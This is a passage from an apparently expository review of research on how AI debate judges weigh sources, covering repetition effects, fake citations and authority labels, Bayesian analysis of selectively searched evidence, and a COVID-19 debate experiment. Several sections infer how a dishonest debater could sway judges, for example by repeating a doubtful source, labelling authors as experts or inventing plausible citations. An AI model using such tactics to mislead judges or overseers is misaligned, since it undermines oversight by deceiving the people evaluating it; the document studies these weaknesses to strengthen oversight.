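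Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without any tables. They compared these answers with the models' choices between conflicting facts, for 15 pairings of sources and 13 models. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference was for the same source its choices favored, and was stronger. In 38 cases, the model stated the opposite preference. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B tended to follow the younger of two people when the facts conflicted, but named the older one as more credible when asked.

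This goes further than Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model's statement about a source often had no effect on its choice. Here, the two sometimes contradicted each other. The students who said they checked sources but rarely did so showed a similar mismatch.

### When a weak source repeats itself

Repetition easily overturned the models' preference for government sources. Schuster and colleagues gave the models a government table and a conflicting table from social media, then repeated the social media table and credited both copies to the same account. All 13 models now favoured the social media version. The repetition moved their preferences by 30 points on average, although it added no new evidence or sources.

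Two further versions separated repetition from agreement. When two accounts each had a copy of the table, the average change was 34 points, barely more than when a single account repeated itself. When the same two accounts appeared together above one table, the change was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government. The models responded mainly to seeing the text twice and hardly at all to how many accounts supported it.

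A debater could cite the same doubtful source in every round, in slightly different words, and gain from it each time. Some AI debaters already repeat themselves often, as GPT-4 did in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran.

Newer models may be less vulnerable to repetition. Zhang and colleagues also had a messenger repeat the same report, and this changed choices by less than 5 points in eight of the 11 models with usable results. But it shifted Claude Opus 4.7 by 17.3 points and GPT-6 Sol by 23.0 in the opposite direction. The study's scenarios stated which original observation each message came from, so the repetition was easier to recognise than with the duplicated tables.

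Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to let simple repetition influence them. These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models they had tested, and trained a copy of it to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. The original model stayed fixed as a reference. They minimised

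L = 0.2 × D(original, no repetition ‖ copy, no repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, no repetition ‖ copy, with repetition).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the copy close to the original model on ordinary questions. The second term penalises the copy when repetition moves its answer away from the one the original gave without repetition. Training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and testing used government agencies and social media users.

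When the model compared a government source with a table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, with the training and an instruction to consider credibility. The model kept about 72.5% of its preference for the government source when nothing was repeated, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When it compared a government source with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

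This training makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily better at judging sources, because it preserves the original's preferences. If the original gave too much weight to official-sounding names, the copy will too. Schuster and colleagues tried the method on only one small model with short tables, where deleting the duplicate would have worked just as well. In a debate, a program can't simply delete repeated material, because a debater may repeat a quotation to answer a new objection.

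### Track records inside a debate

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied accurate text identifying the source. Zhang and colleagues even gave the models a complete record of eight verified cases for each source. A debate judge would usually hear about a source's record from a debater, who may exaggerate it or make it up.

This changes which judge is best. GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record, which is what a judge should do when the records are true. But if a dishonest debater claimed that independent checks had confirmed seven of the Free Breathing Institute's last eight reports, GPT-6 Sol might be the easiest judge to fool. Qwen3.8-27B would probably not be fooled, but only because it ignores true records too. Zhang and colleagues warn that people could use misleading descriptions of sources to steer a model's judgment.

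Restating the records just before the question increased their influence on the two larger Qwen models, so an honest debater who has found real evidence of a source's past errors might also benefit from repeating it in the final round. This would need testing, because the restatements in the experiment were neutral and came from the researchers, while in a debate the other side could dispute them.

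Researchers could try the swap directly on debates by taking finished transcripts, exchanging the evidence about two sources' past accuracy, and asking the judge for a new verdict. They would also need versions in which that evidence is false and the opponent says so, to test whether the judge follows only good evidence about a source or any claim about it.

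## How the mere presence of a citation sways judges

A debate judge often knows nothing about a source except what the citation contains, such as a name, a date and perhaps a link. Several experiments measure how much this information alone affects a verdict by changing only the reference or label attached to an answer. A judge shows authority bias when it gives a statement more weight for naming an authority, regardless of the evidence behind it.

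In these experiments, people rate a chatbot's answers or models choose between two texts. None of the experiments is a debate, and nobody points out that a reference is irrelevant or invented.

### How the tests work

Suppose a judge reads two answers to a question about masks and picks the first. The researchers then add a reference to a non-existent book on air filters to the second answer and ask the judge again. The judge has learned nothing new about masks, so the verdict should stay the same. The share of verdicts that change over many such pairs is a first measure of how much the mere presence of a citation sways the judge.

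The share of verdicts that change overstates the reference's effect, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and sometimes give a different verdict on the same question. Researchers also need to repeat the original question and measure the share of verdicts that change anyway. Subtracting this share from the first gives a better estimate of the reference's effect.

The edit must also change nothing but the citation. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which a model adds invented studies and academic jargon to wrong answers and makes right answers casual and hesitant. A changed verdict could then come from the jargon or the hesitant tone as easily as from the citation.

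### People trust answers more when they have references

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were small numbers in brackets, and the web address appeared only when the person hovered over one. Some people got citations to pages that a Google search had returned for the answer, while others got citations to random pages from earlier participants' questions.

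The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the gain came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five citations was not significant.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but the gain was so small that it only weakly supports this claim. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. Relevant citations scored 0.39 points higher than no citations, which leaves random ones about 0.13 points above none.

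The penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. People could discover that a citation was irrelevant only by hovering over it, and they did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. For checking to account for the whole penalty, trust in those few answers would have had to collapse, but it still averaged 7.55. Some of the penalty probably comes from other differences between the groups, such as the questions they asked.

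The 7.55 among people who looked at a random citation was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations, so they seem to have neither rewarded nor penalized the answer for having one. They also trusted the chatbot's later answers as much as before.

Across all the cited answers, people who checked tended to report lower trust. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. "Checking" here required only seeing a web address, not reading the page.

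In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The text of each answer stayed the same, but some people saw it with references and others without. Those who saw references were randomly given either accurate ones or ones that were broken, invalid or made up.

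References significantly raised trust in the answer and willingness to share it with a friend, and bad references raised them as much as good ones did. The effect was larger among people with less education. This is better evidence than the first experiment that people respond to the presence of a reference rather than its content. However, these people were rating search results, so they did not have to reach a verdict and had no opponent to warn them about bad references.

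### Invented references and model judges

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model judges on several biases, including this one. According to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), these experiments showed that made-up citations could make model judges less accurate.

Ye and colleagues then tested six models on 150 pairs of answers. A language model invented a plausible source and added it to one answer in each pair. To illustrate the method, they add a reference to page 143 of a book called *Advanced Algorithms for Computational Mathematics* to the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8.

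The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict after this edit and how often it did so when asked the same question again.

| Judge | Changed after a fake citation | Changed on a plain repeat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 |
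| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 1.0 |

With only 150 pairs, a difference of about 6 or 7 points could be due to chance, so there is no clear effect for Claude 3.5 or GPT-4-Turbo. The comparison is also inexact because the repeat rates are for all 439 pairs, not just the 150 taken from them.

The table counts changes in either direction, so a judge that became suspicious of an invented book and turned against the answer would count the same as one the book persuaded. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which judges openly favoured an answer because it had citations, but they don't report how many of the changes were like this.

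Web addresses changed the fewest verdicts in every model, while invented books and quotations changed more. This is mildly reassuring for debates that cite web pages. It also means these judges were least swayed by the form of citation that an opponent can check most easily.

All six models are now old.

### Labels that the judge doesn't mention

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested labels, which can be even shorter than citations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt stated who had written each text or when. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again, with the models' randomness turned off.

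For example, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62% of pairs when that answer was labelled as written by an expert and the second as coming from an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer in 44% of pairs, a shift of 18 percentage points. The table shows the shift towards the label named first, in percentage points.

| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
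|---|---|---|---|---|
| New (2025) or old (1950) | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert or unknown | 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The date had the largest effect on answers to factual questions. Those answers came from Reddit, which didn't exist in 1950, so a judge could have noticed from the text that the label was false.

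The small shifts are weak evidence. In 100 pairs, chance could produce a net change of five verdicts, even if all five moved the same way. The ranking of language models above unknown sources is based entirely on changes of that size, although all four point in the same direction. The figures are also net, so if some verdicts moved against the label, more verdicts changed than the table shows.

Marioriyad and colleagues argue that a faithful judge should ignore who wrote a text and when. That seems right for a story, but less so for a factual answer that the judge can't check, because real expertise is some evidence that the answer is correct. But GPT-4o gave weight to the "expert" label with no sign that it was true. In a debate, the label comes from a debater with a stake in the outcome, so without support it should count for much less than it did here.

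Each judge also had to give a brief reason for its choice. None of these reasons mentioned a label. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness, including in the comparisons where the labels had shifted many verdicts.

By contrast, the judges in the examples from Ye and colleagues openly praised citations. This may be because a citation inside an answer looks like part of the answer's quality, while a separate note about its author does not. Someone who audits a debate judge by reading its explanations might therefore notice that it favors answers with citations but miss that it favors answers attributed to an "expert". Swapping the labels and rerunning the judge would reveal both biases.

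In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) removed differences in quality almost completely by having one model write two paraphrases of the same summary. They then attached different labels to the paraphrases and asked five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) which was better. The right answer was a tie, which the judges were allowed to call, but with a plain prompt and no labels they almost never did.

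In one test, judges gave a verdict on summaries with misleading labels and then saw the true labels. They reversed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were unchanged and equally good. The reversal rate fell to between 5% and 22% under a stricter procedure, in which the judge wrote notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, and could not edit them when scoring. This procedure also raised the share of ties to between 82% and 94%.

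Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly reduced the reversals. When one summary used a more confident tone, judges given these criteria were more easily swayed than judges given the plain prompt. A list of criteria can apparently give a judge more ways to justify a preference it formed for other reasons.

Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and their judges are far weaker than current leading models. Their result also concerns nearly equivalent summaries, where any small influence can decide the verdict. Real debates can be almost as evenly matched when both sides have decent evidence.

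### When a fake citation makes a model more sceptical

A test of newer models suggests that a citation may not always help the side that uses it. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims from science, law, medicine and general knowledge. Each claim appeared both without a citation and with a real or invented one. Another model marked whether each response was factually wrong.

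In the table, the individual effects of invented citations on false claims range from a fall of 13.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a rise of 4.6 points.

| Model | Errors on true claims without a citation | Change with a fake citation | Effect of a fake citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | +22.3 points | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | +19.6 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | +15.0 | Fewer errors |
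| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | +10.2 | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | +3.8 | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | +3.7 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | +3.2 | No clear effect |

For the first three models, both columns would make sense if an invented citation makes a model more inclined to reject whatever claim comes with it. The model would then wrongly reject more true claims and rightly reject more false ones, which is close to the opposite of authority bias. The other models don't fit this pattern, so a debater could not assume that the same trick would work on every judge.

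Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. But "real" meant only that the publication existed. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, so a statement about biology might cite a legal case. A model that doubted a true statement because of this mismatch was reacting to a real flaw, even though it drew the wrong conclusion.

Khurana and colleagues also varied the journals' prestige and the authors' apparent nationality, but neither made a noticeable difference. The kind of source did affect models' choices in experiments by Schuster and colleagues, so models may distinguish a government from a social media account but not a famous journal from an obscure one.

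These models responded to one claim at a time, whereas a debate judge compares two cases and has to pick a winner even if it grows suspicious of both sides' citations. Still, the results suggest that attaching a careless reference to a true claim could be worse for an honest debater than attaching none.

### Why references did little on real web pages

An older experiment, reported in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), found that references hardly helped. It used real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. Models including GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2 were given one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and asked to answer using only those passages. A passage's win rate was the share of its contests in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported.

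The researchers then edited the "yes" passages and measured the change in win rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should have no effect on persuasiveness. Compared with that, adding scientific references, a neutral tone or more background information had no benefit or lowered the win rate. Making the passage look more relevant did help. Just adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

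Some of the edits changed more than they should have. One neutral rewrite weakened the claim that a landline is "probably more secure than a cell phone" to say only that landlines "may offer" more secure communication, and it dropped the advice to use a landline to verify strange requests. A lower win rate after such an edit could reflect the weaker claim rather than indifference to tone. One of the edits meant to increase relevance also improved clarity, because it added a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious.

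The opening sentence about the question is a cleaner test because it adds no evidence and takes no side. Its effect is good evidence that these models favored text that superficially matched the question.

Wan and colleagues and Ye and colleagues set different tasks, which may explain why their results on references seem to disagree. Ye and colleagues asked which of two answers was better, and people often regard references as part of a good answer. In Wan and colleagues' web page experiment, the model had to find an answer in two passages. A reference doesn't change which answer a passage gives, whereas a sentence that repeats the question makes the passage easier to use. The passages also averaged 365 words, so one added reference was a small part of what the model read.

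An AI debate combines both tasks. The judge compares two arguments, as in the tests of authority bias, but each argument may include passages from web pages. It is reasonable to expect a debater's own references to affect the judge more than footnotes in a passage the debater quotes, though none of these experiments tests that.

### What a debater would learn from such a judge

None of these experiments trained a debater, so the following is inference from what their judges rewarded.

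If a judge rewards references without examining them, a debater has little reason to find good ones. With human judges like those in the two trust experiments, an irrelevant or broken reference might work nearly as well as a sound one, and a single reference nearly as well as five. Extra references could hurt the debater, since 58% of people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

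The debater would also learn which details to mention. With a judge like GPT-4o, it could gain by calling an author an expert and stressing that a page is recent, even if these facts are irrelevant to the question. With the models Wan and colleagues tested, it could choose passages that repeat the question's wording over passages with stronger evidence. Citing a book instead of a web page might help too, and would make the claim harder for the other side to check.

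Debaters would learn different habits from different judges. A debater trained against a judge model that penalizes odd-looking citations might learn to invent more plausible ones or to leave out references altogether, neither of which would make its claims more accurate.

The experiments can't show how an opponent changes these incentives. Both sides can add references, which may cancel out the advantage of having one. The opponent can also open the cited page and tell the judge if it is about something else, whereas people in the chatbot experiment had to find this out for themselves and checked only about one in ten of the cited answers. But a warning helps only if the judge then gives the citation less weight. In the chatbot experiment, people who saw that a citation was irrelevant trusted the next answer as much as before. If a judge reacted the same way, a debater could use many bad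 citations without losing the judge's trust.

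## How much a page chosen by a debater should count

Many judges in the experiments on references gave an answer credit just for citing something. The credit a citation deserves depends partly on how the debater found the page, and probability theory can show how much this matters. The numbers below are illustrative and assume a judge who makes no reasoning errors.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

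A page is evidence for a claim if a judge would be more likely to see it when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

LR = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

The judge multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose the claim is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, and that a web page on the subject supports the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. If the judge opens one page at random and it supports the claim, the ratio is 0.6/0.05 = 12. An undecided judge would go from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. A judge who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would end at 3 to 1, or 75%.

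If a page would contain the same statement whether or not the claim was true, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds that the claim is true, however official the page looks.

### What searching does to the ratio

A debater looks for a page that supports its position and shows it to the judge. The judge learns that someone who wanted a supporting page found one, which is much less surprising than finding one at random.

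Suppose the debater searches n pages and shows one that supports the claim. The search fails only if none of the n pages does, which has probability (1 − 0.6)ⁿ if the claim is true and (1 − 0.05)ⁿ if it is false. The ratio is therefore

LR = [1 − (1 − 0.6)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ].

This assumes that the pages are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one page's support doesn't make another's more or less likely. It also assumes that the debater would search just as hard for supporting pages if the claim were false. The last column of the table shows the ratio for stricter sources, which support a false claim with probability 0.002 instead of 0.05.

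| Pages searched | Chance of finding support if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Ratio with stricter sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 12 | 300 |
| 5 | 99% | 23% | 4.4 | 99 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 | 50 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 64% | 1.6 | 25 |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 1.08 | 10.5 |

After searching 50 pages, a debater will almost always find one that supports its side, so the judge learns almost nothing from seeing it. An undecided judge should move only from 50% to 52%.

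The pages left out could reverse the conclusion. If one page out of ten supports the claim and nine don't, the ratio for the full set is 12 × (0.4/0.95)⁹, or about 1 to 200 against the claim. The ratio of 2.5 is right for a judge who knows the debater searched ten pages but doesn't know what the other nine contained.

Stricter sources keep much of their value because a debater with a false claim usually can't find one that agrees. After a long search, it hardly matters how often such sources support true claims. If they did so only 30% of the time, the ratio at 50 pages would still be 10.5. A judge should therefore prefer sources that rarely support false claims, even if they also leave out many true ones.

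The 0.002 figure has to cover every way a supporting citation could reach the judge when the claim is false, including a debater's misreading of a sound page. If misreadings raised it to 0.01, the ratio at 50 pages would drop to 2.5. Baethge and Jergas found that sources are misreported fairly often even in medical journal articles, so careful sources don't protect a judge from careless or dishonest citation.

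Another remedy is to ask for more pages. A debater who searches 50 ordinary pages will almost always find at least five that support a true claim, but will find that many for a false claim only about 10% of the time, so five independent pages would have a combined ratio of nearly 10. A judge who forgot about the search and multiplied five ratios of 12 together would get almost 250,000.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar problem, in which a sender has n true pieces of evidence and can show only one. The receiver knows n and corrects for the sender's bias, so it isn't misled on average. Its estimate still becomes less precise, because the sender tends to pick extreme examples. With some distributions of evidence, the receiver does better with a poorly informed sender who shares its preferences than with an expert who doesn't. For debate,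 this suggests that giving debaters more searches can make a single citation less informative.

### When the judge doesn't know how long the debater searched

A judge who doesn't know n has to average the probabilities before taking their ratio. Suppose the debater is equally likely to have searched one page or 50. The average chance of finding support is 80% if the claim is true and about 49% if it is false, which gives a ratio of 1.6. Averaging the two ratios, 12 and 1.08, would give 6.5, which is far too high. The possibility of a long search lowers the value of the citation even if the debater opened only one page.

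*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses this kind of suspicion. Its motivating example is the drug industry, where companies must register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug's approval and hide or delay bad results. The paper cites a count by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, who found that only about 41% of trials due to report results did so within a year.

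In the model, a sender runs one public experiment and can then run more in secret, disclosing only the results it likes. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most t extra experiments, secrecy does no harm, because the sender can run t uninformative experiments and disclose them all, which proves that it hid none. When the receiver is sufficiently unsure about the limit, the sender may persuade less effectively than it could by committing to hide nothing.

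The receiver's suspicion of a hidden experiment matters only if the sender would gain from running another one. In one example, the receiver takes the sender's favourite action once the probability of a good state passes two-thirds. At three-quarters, the receiver has no reason to suspect a hidden experiment because the sender has nothing more to gain, but at one-half the sender could still gain from one. A debater whose reward rises with every extra vote, as in the training by Kenton and colleagues, nearly always has a reason to keep searching.

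A fixed allowance of page visits, with a list of every page opened, would give the judge an upper limit on n. But a debater may remember from training which websites agree with which claims. It could then go straight to a suitable page, and the list would contain only that page, even though the debater had in effect chosen it from many more.

### Three pages copied from one press release

Suppose a hospital's press release reports that cotton masks performed worse in its tests, and the judge gives this a ratio of 3. Three news sites then publish the same sentence. If each site had tested masks independently, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, enough to make an undecided judge 96% confident. But if all three copied the release, the ratio is still 3, and the judge should stop at 75%.

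Once the release exists, a site that copies everything will publish the sentence whether or not it is true. The second and third pages therefore each have a ratio of 1, and the combined ratio is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3.

A site that checks releases before publishing them adds some evidence. If it would publish every accurate release but reject half of the false ones, its decision to publish has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, which raises the total from 3 to 6. The judge needs to know whether the site could have found a mistake and would then have dropped the story. Zhang and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how much they respond to independence.

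Copying also changes the selection calculation, because n should count independent sources rather than web addresses. If the 50 pages a debater opened each repeat one of five studies, the debater had only five chances to find support, and the ratio is 4.4 instead of 1.08. But asking for five independent pages doesn't protect a judge if five copies of one study can pass as independent.

### What the opponent's silence reveals

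Economists have long studied how to use information from people with a stake in the decision. In the basic argument, a seller can prove a product's quality or stay silent, but can't lie. Sellers of the best products benefit from providing proof. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has something worse, so sellers of the next-best products provide proof too, and so on down the scale, until buyers conclude that any seller who stays silent has the worst product.

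In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. A decision-maker may not need competition if they reason strategically and know which facts matter and what each party wants. Competition is not generally enough for a less capable decision-maker, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and strategic reasoning.

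This is encouraging for AI debate, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But the result depends on information that the decision-maker can verify. Confirming that a quotation appears on a page doesn't verify what the page claims, so a debater can still answer a reliable page with an unreliable one.

Silence is also hard to interpret if the opponent may not have looked for evidence. Suppose the opponent argues that homemade masks work equally well but cites no page. Each page it opens would support its answer with probability 0.6 if that answer is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. The table shows how much its silence favours the mask claim, depending on how confident the judge is that the opponent searched ten pages of its own.

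| Probability that the opponent searched | Ratio in favour of the mask claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 6.4 |
| 99% | 60 |
| 100% | About 5,700 |

The last figure is unrealistically high for any debate, but the table shows how much a small doubt about the search weakens the inference. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) proves more generally that a sender's silence looks worse the more likely the sender was to have information. A judge should therefore give more weight to an opponent's silence on a well-studied question, where any competent search would find something, than on an obscure one.

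*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who investigates in secret and has limited ability to misreport the findings. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. So a sceptical judge can sometimes do well without watching the debater search, but this result, like the others, depends on both sides reasoning perfectly.

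Adding an opponent doesn't necessarily make a debater reveal more evidence. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, each sender receives its own information and wants to push the decision-maker's belief in one direction. If disclosing and concealing cost nothing, a sender hides the same evidence whether or not there is a second sender, so adding the second sender helps the decision-maker only through what that sender reveals.

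Costs change this. When disclosure is costly, each sender discloses less if the other discloses more, and adding a sender can leave the decision-maker worse off, even if the two senders have opposite aims. When concealment is costly, each sender discloses more if the other does, and adding a sender always helps the decision-maker. Tight word limits resemble a disclosure cost because every quotation takes space from argument, while a penalty for hiding a page the debater opened would be a concealment cost. Applying the result to debate is speculative because the model has no rounds of rebuttal.

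### When the opponent has only weaker sources

An opponent may cite something unimpressive instead of staying silent. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) helps interpret such a citation. In one version of its model, the evidence is independent, so the judge can add the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. If each debater shows its strongest evidence first, no later item can be stronger than the latest one. An opponent whose latest citation has a ratio of 2 can therefore change the odds by a factor of at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 with three more citations. If those are all it has left and the odds against it are already 20 to 1, the judge can stop without affecting the verdict.

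The judge in this model takes all evidence at face value, ignoring that the debaters selected it. Its final error, in log-odds, is the difference between the evidence that each side has left unshown. The two sides' selection therefore cancels out only if both have left about the same amount unshown. In the illustrative search of 50 pages, the side with the right answer would have about 30 supporting pages and the other side two or three. They look evenly matched if each cites one page, but the weaker side would usually run out of pages if each tried to cite five.

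A weak first citation is some evidence of a weak case but doesn't prove it, because real debaters don't always lead with their strongest evidence. Michael and colleagues found that honest debaters sometimes leave it out, and a dishonest one might save a misleading page for the last round, when nobody can answer it.

### Learning about a source from what it says

The calculations so far assume that the judge knows how often a kind of source supports false claims. With a source like the invented Free Breathing Institute, the judge may have little besides the claim itself to judge the source by. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2004) models a judge who updates beliefs about a claim and its source together.

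In their basic model, a reliable source is always right, while an unreliable one makes the claim with probability a whether or not it is true. If the judge thinks the source is reliable with probability r, the claim has the ratio

LR = [r + a(1 − r)] / [a(1 − r)].

When r and a are both 0.5, the ratio is 3. If the Institute sells homemade masks and would praise them regardless of the facts, a is close to 1 and the ratio falls to about 2.

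The judge's trust in the source also changes. If the judge gave the claim a probability of h beforehand, the new probability that the source is reliable is

hr / [hr + a(1 − r)].

Suppose the judge thought there was a 10% chance that homemade masks work as well as surgical ones. If the Institute says they do, the judge's estimate rises to 25% (again with r and a at 0.5), but the judge's trust in the Institute falls from 50% to 17%. The Institute's next claim about an unrelated subject will have a ratio of 1.4 instead of 3.

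This is sensible if the judge's initial view was well founded. But if homemade masks do work as well, the judge has penalised the Institute for telling the truth. The calculation can't correct this mistake without an outside check on the claim, such as a record of whether the Institute's earlier statements turned out to be true.

A debater could also exploit this process by first quoting the Institute on something the judge already believes with 90% confidence. This would raise the judge's trust in the Institute to 64% and the likelihood ratio of its next claim to 4.6. Raising trust that much would be a mistake, because the debater picked the quotation for that purpose, which makes it weak evidence of reliability. Some judges in Marcellino's experiment made a similar mistake after checking statements that were true but irrelevant.

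A passage that has no bearing on the claim doesn't support it, however trusted the source. More generally, the Bayesian account predicts that an argument's strength and its source's reliability multiply each other's effects, so a reliable source helps a strong argument more than a weak one. Hahn, Harris and Corner found this pattern in people's judgements in two experiments (*Argument Content and Argument Source*, 2009).

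### Whether rough estimates are good enough

One objection is that no judge knows any of these numbers. Nobody has measured how often web pages support false claims about masks, and the rate surely differs between subjects. A judge who invents the inputs may get a precise-looking answer that is no better than a guess, and may trust it more because it came from a formula.

The objection is correct about the exact values. For stricter sources at 50 pages, raising the false-support rate from 0.002 to 0.01 lowered the ratio from 10.5 to 2.5, and few judges could tell those two rates apart.

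As long as pages support true claims more often than false ones, a longer search still lowers the ratio of a single chosen page, though never below 1. In a search of 50 pages, raising the false-support rate for ordinary pages from 0.02 to 0.1 lowers the ratio only from about 1.6 to 1.01, so the chosen page is weak evidence throughout that range. A page that copies another adds nothing, whatever the ratio of the original. A judge can apply this without a formula by asking how hard it would have been to find such a page if the claim were false.

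Rough estimates can't reliably rank two citations when one source is stricter but took more tries to find. With the numbers in the first table, an ordinary page found on the first try has a ratio of 12, while a stricter source found after 50 tries has a ratio of 10.5. A small change in either estimate would reverse their order, so a judge with only a vague idea of the rates should treat the two citations as about equally strong.

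## What happened when AI debaters cited real web pages

A judge who reasoned perfectly would give less weight to a web page that a debater had searched for, but real judges may not. Rahman and colleagues ran debates about COVID-19 to find out whether debate helps people who hold strong beliefs about a subject. Both sides cited web pages, and the judges were people and language models. The study's method and transcripts also provide some evidence about how well judges assess sources, although it was not designed to measure this.

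### How the COVID-19 debates worked

GPT-4o screened claims from the Check-COVID dataset against six criteria, including that non-experts would find the false version plausible and that reliable sources could settle the claim. After a further check by hand, 121 claims remained. GPT-4o also played the debaters and the consultant.

The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then followed three rounds of argument and could question the debaters or the consultant. Afterwards, the judge answered again and explained the decision. Each session took about 11 minutes.

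All 68 judges did consultancies, which produced 448 usable sessions. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates produced another 448 sessions.

The debate judges had therefore been chosen for careful reasoning and had already practised the task. They don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, because accuracy before any arguments was similar in debate and consultancy sessions. But careful reasoners may learn more from any argument, so some of debate's advantage could come from the choice of judges. Assigning people to debate or consultancy at random would have removed this doubt.

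### What debate did to accuracy

The table shows how often the human judges were right before and after the arguments.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 |

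Debate improved people's answers by 6.9 points, and consultancy made them worse by 1.4. The remaining 1.8 points of the overall 10.1-point gap existed before anyone read an argument.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy but raised the sceptics'. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance, and a test of whether the advantage differs between the two groups was inconclusive.

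In the consultancies, a single adviser with web citations could be persuasive even when it was wrong. Judges agreed with the consultant at the end of 84% of sessions when it argued for the right answer, and 63% when it argued for the wrong one. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, about half abandoned their answer. Mainstream judges did so in 61% of these sessions and sceptics in 39%. This difference may be because the consultants often cited bodies such as the World Health Organization, which people with mainstream views tend to trust, but the researchers didn't test this.

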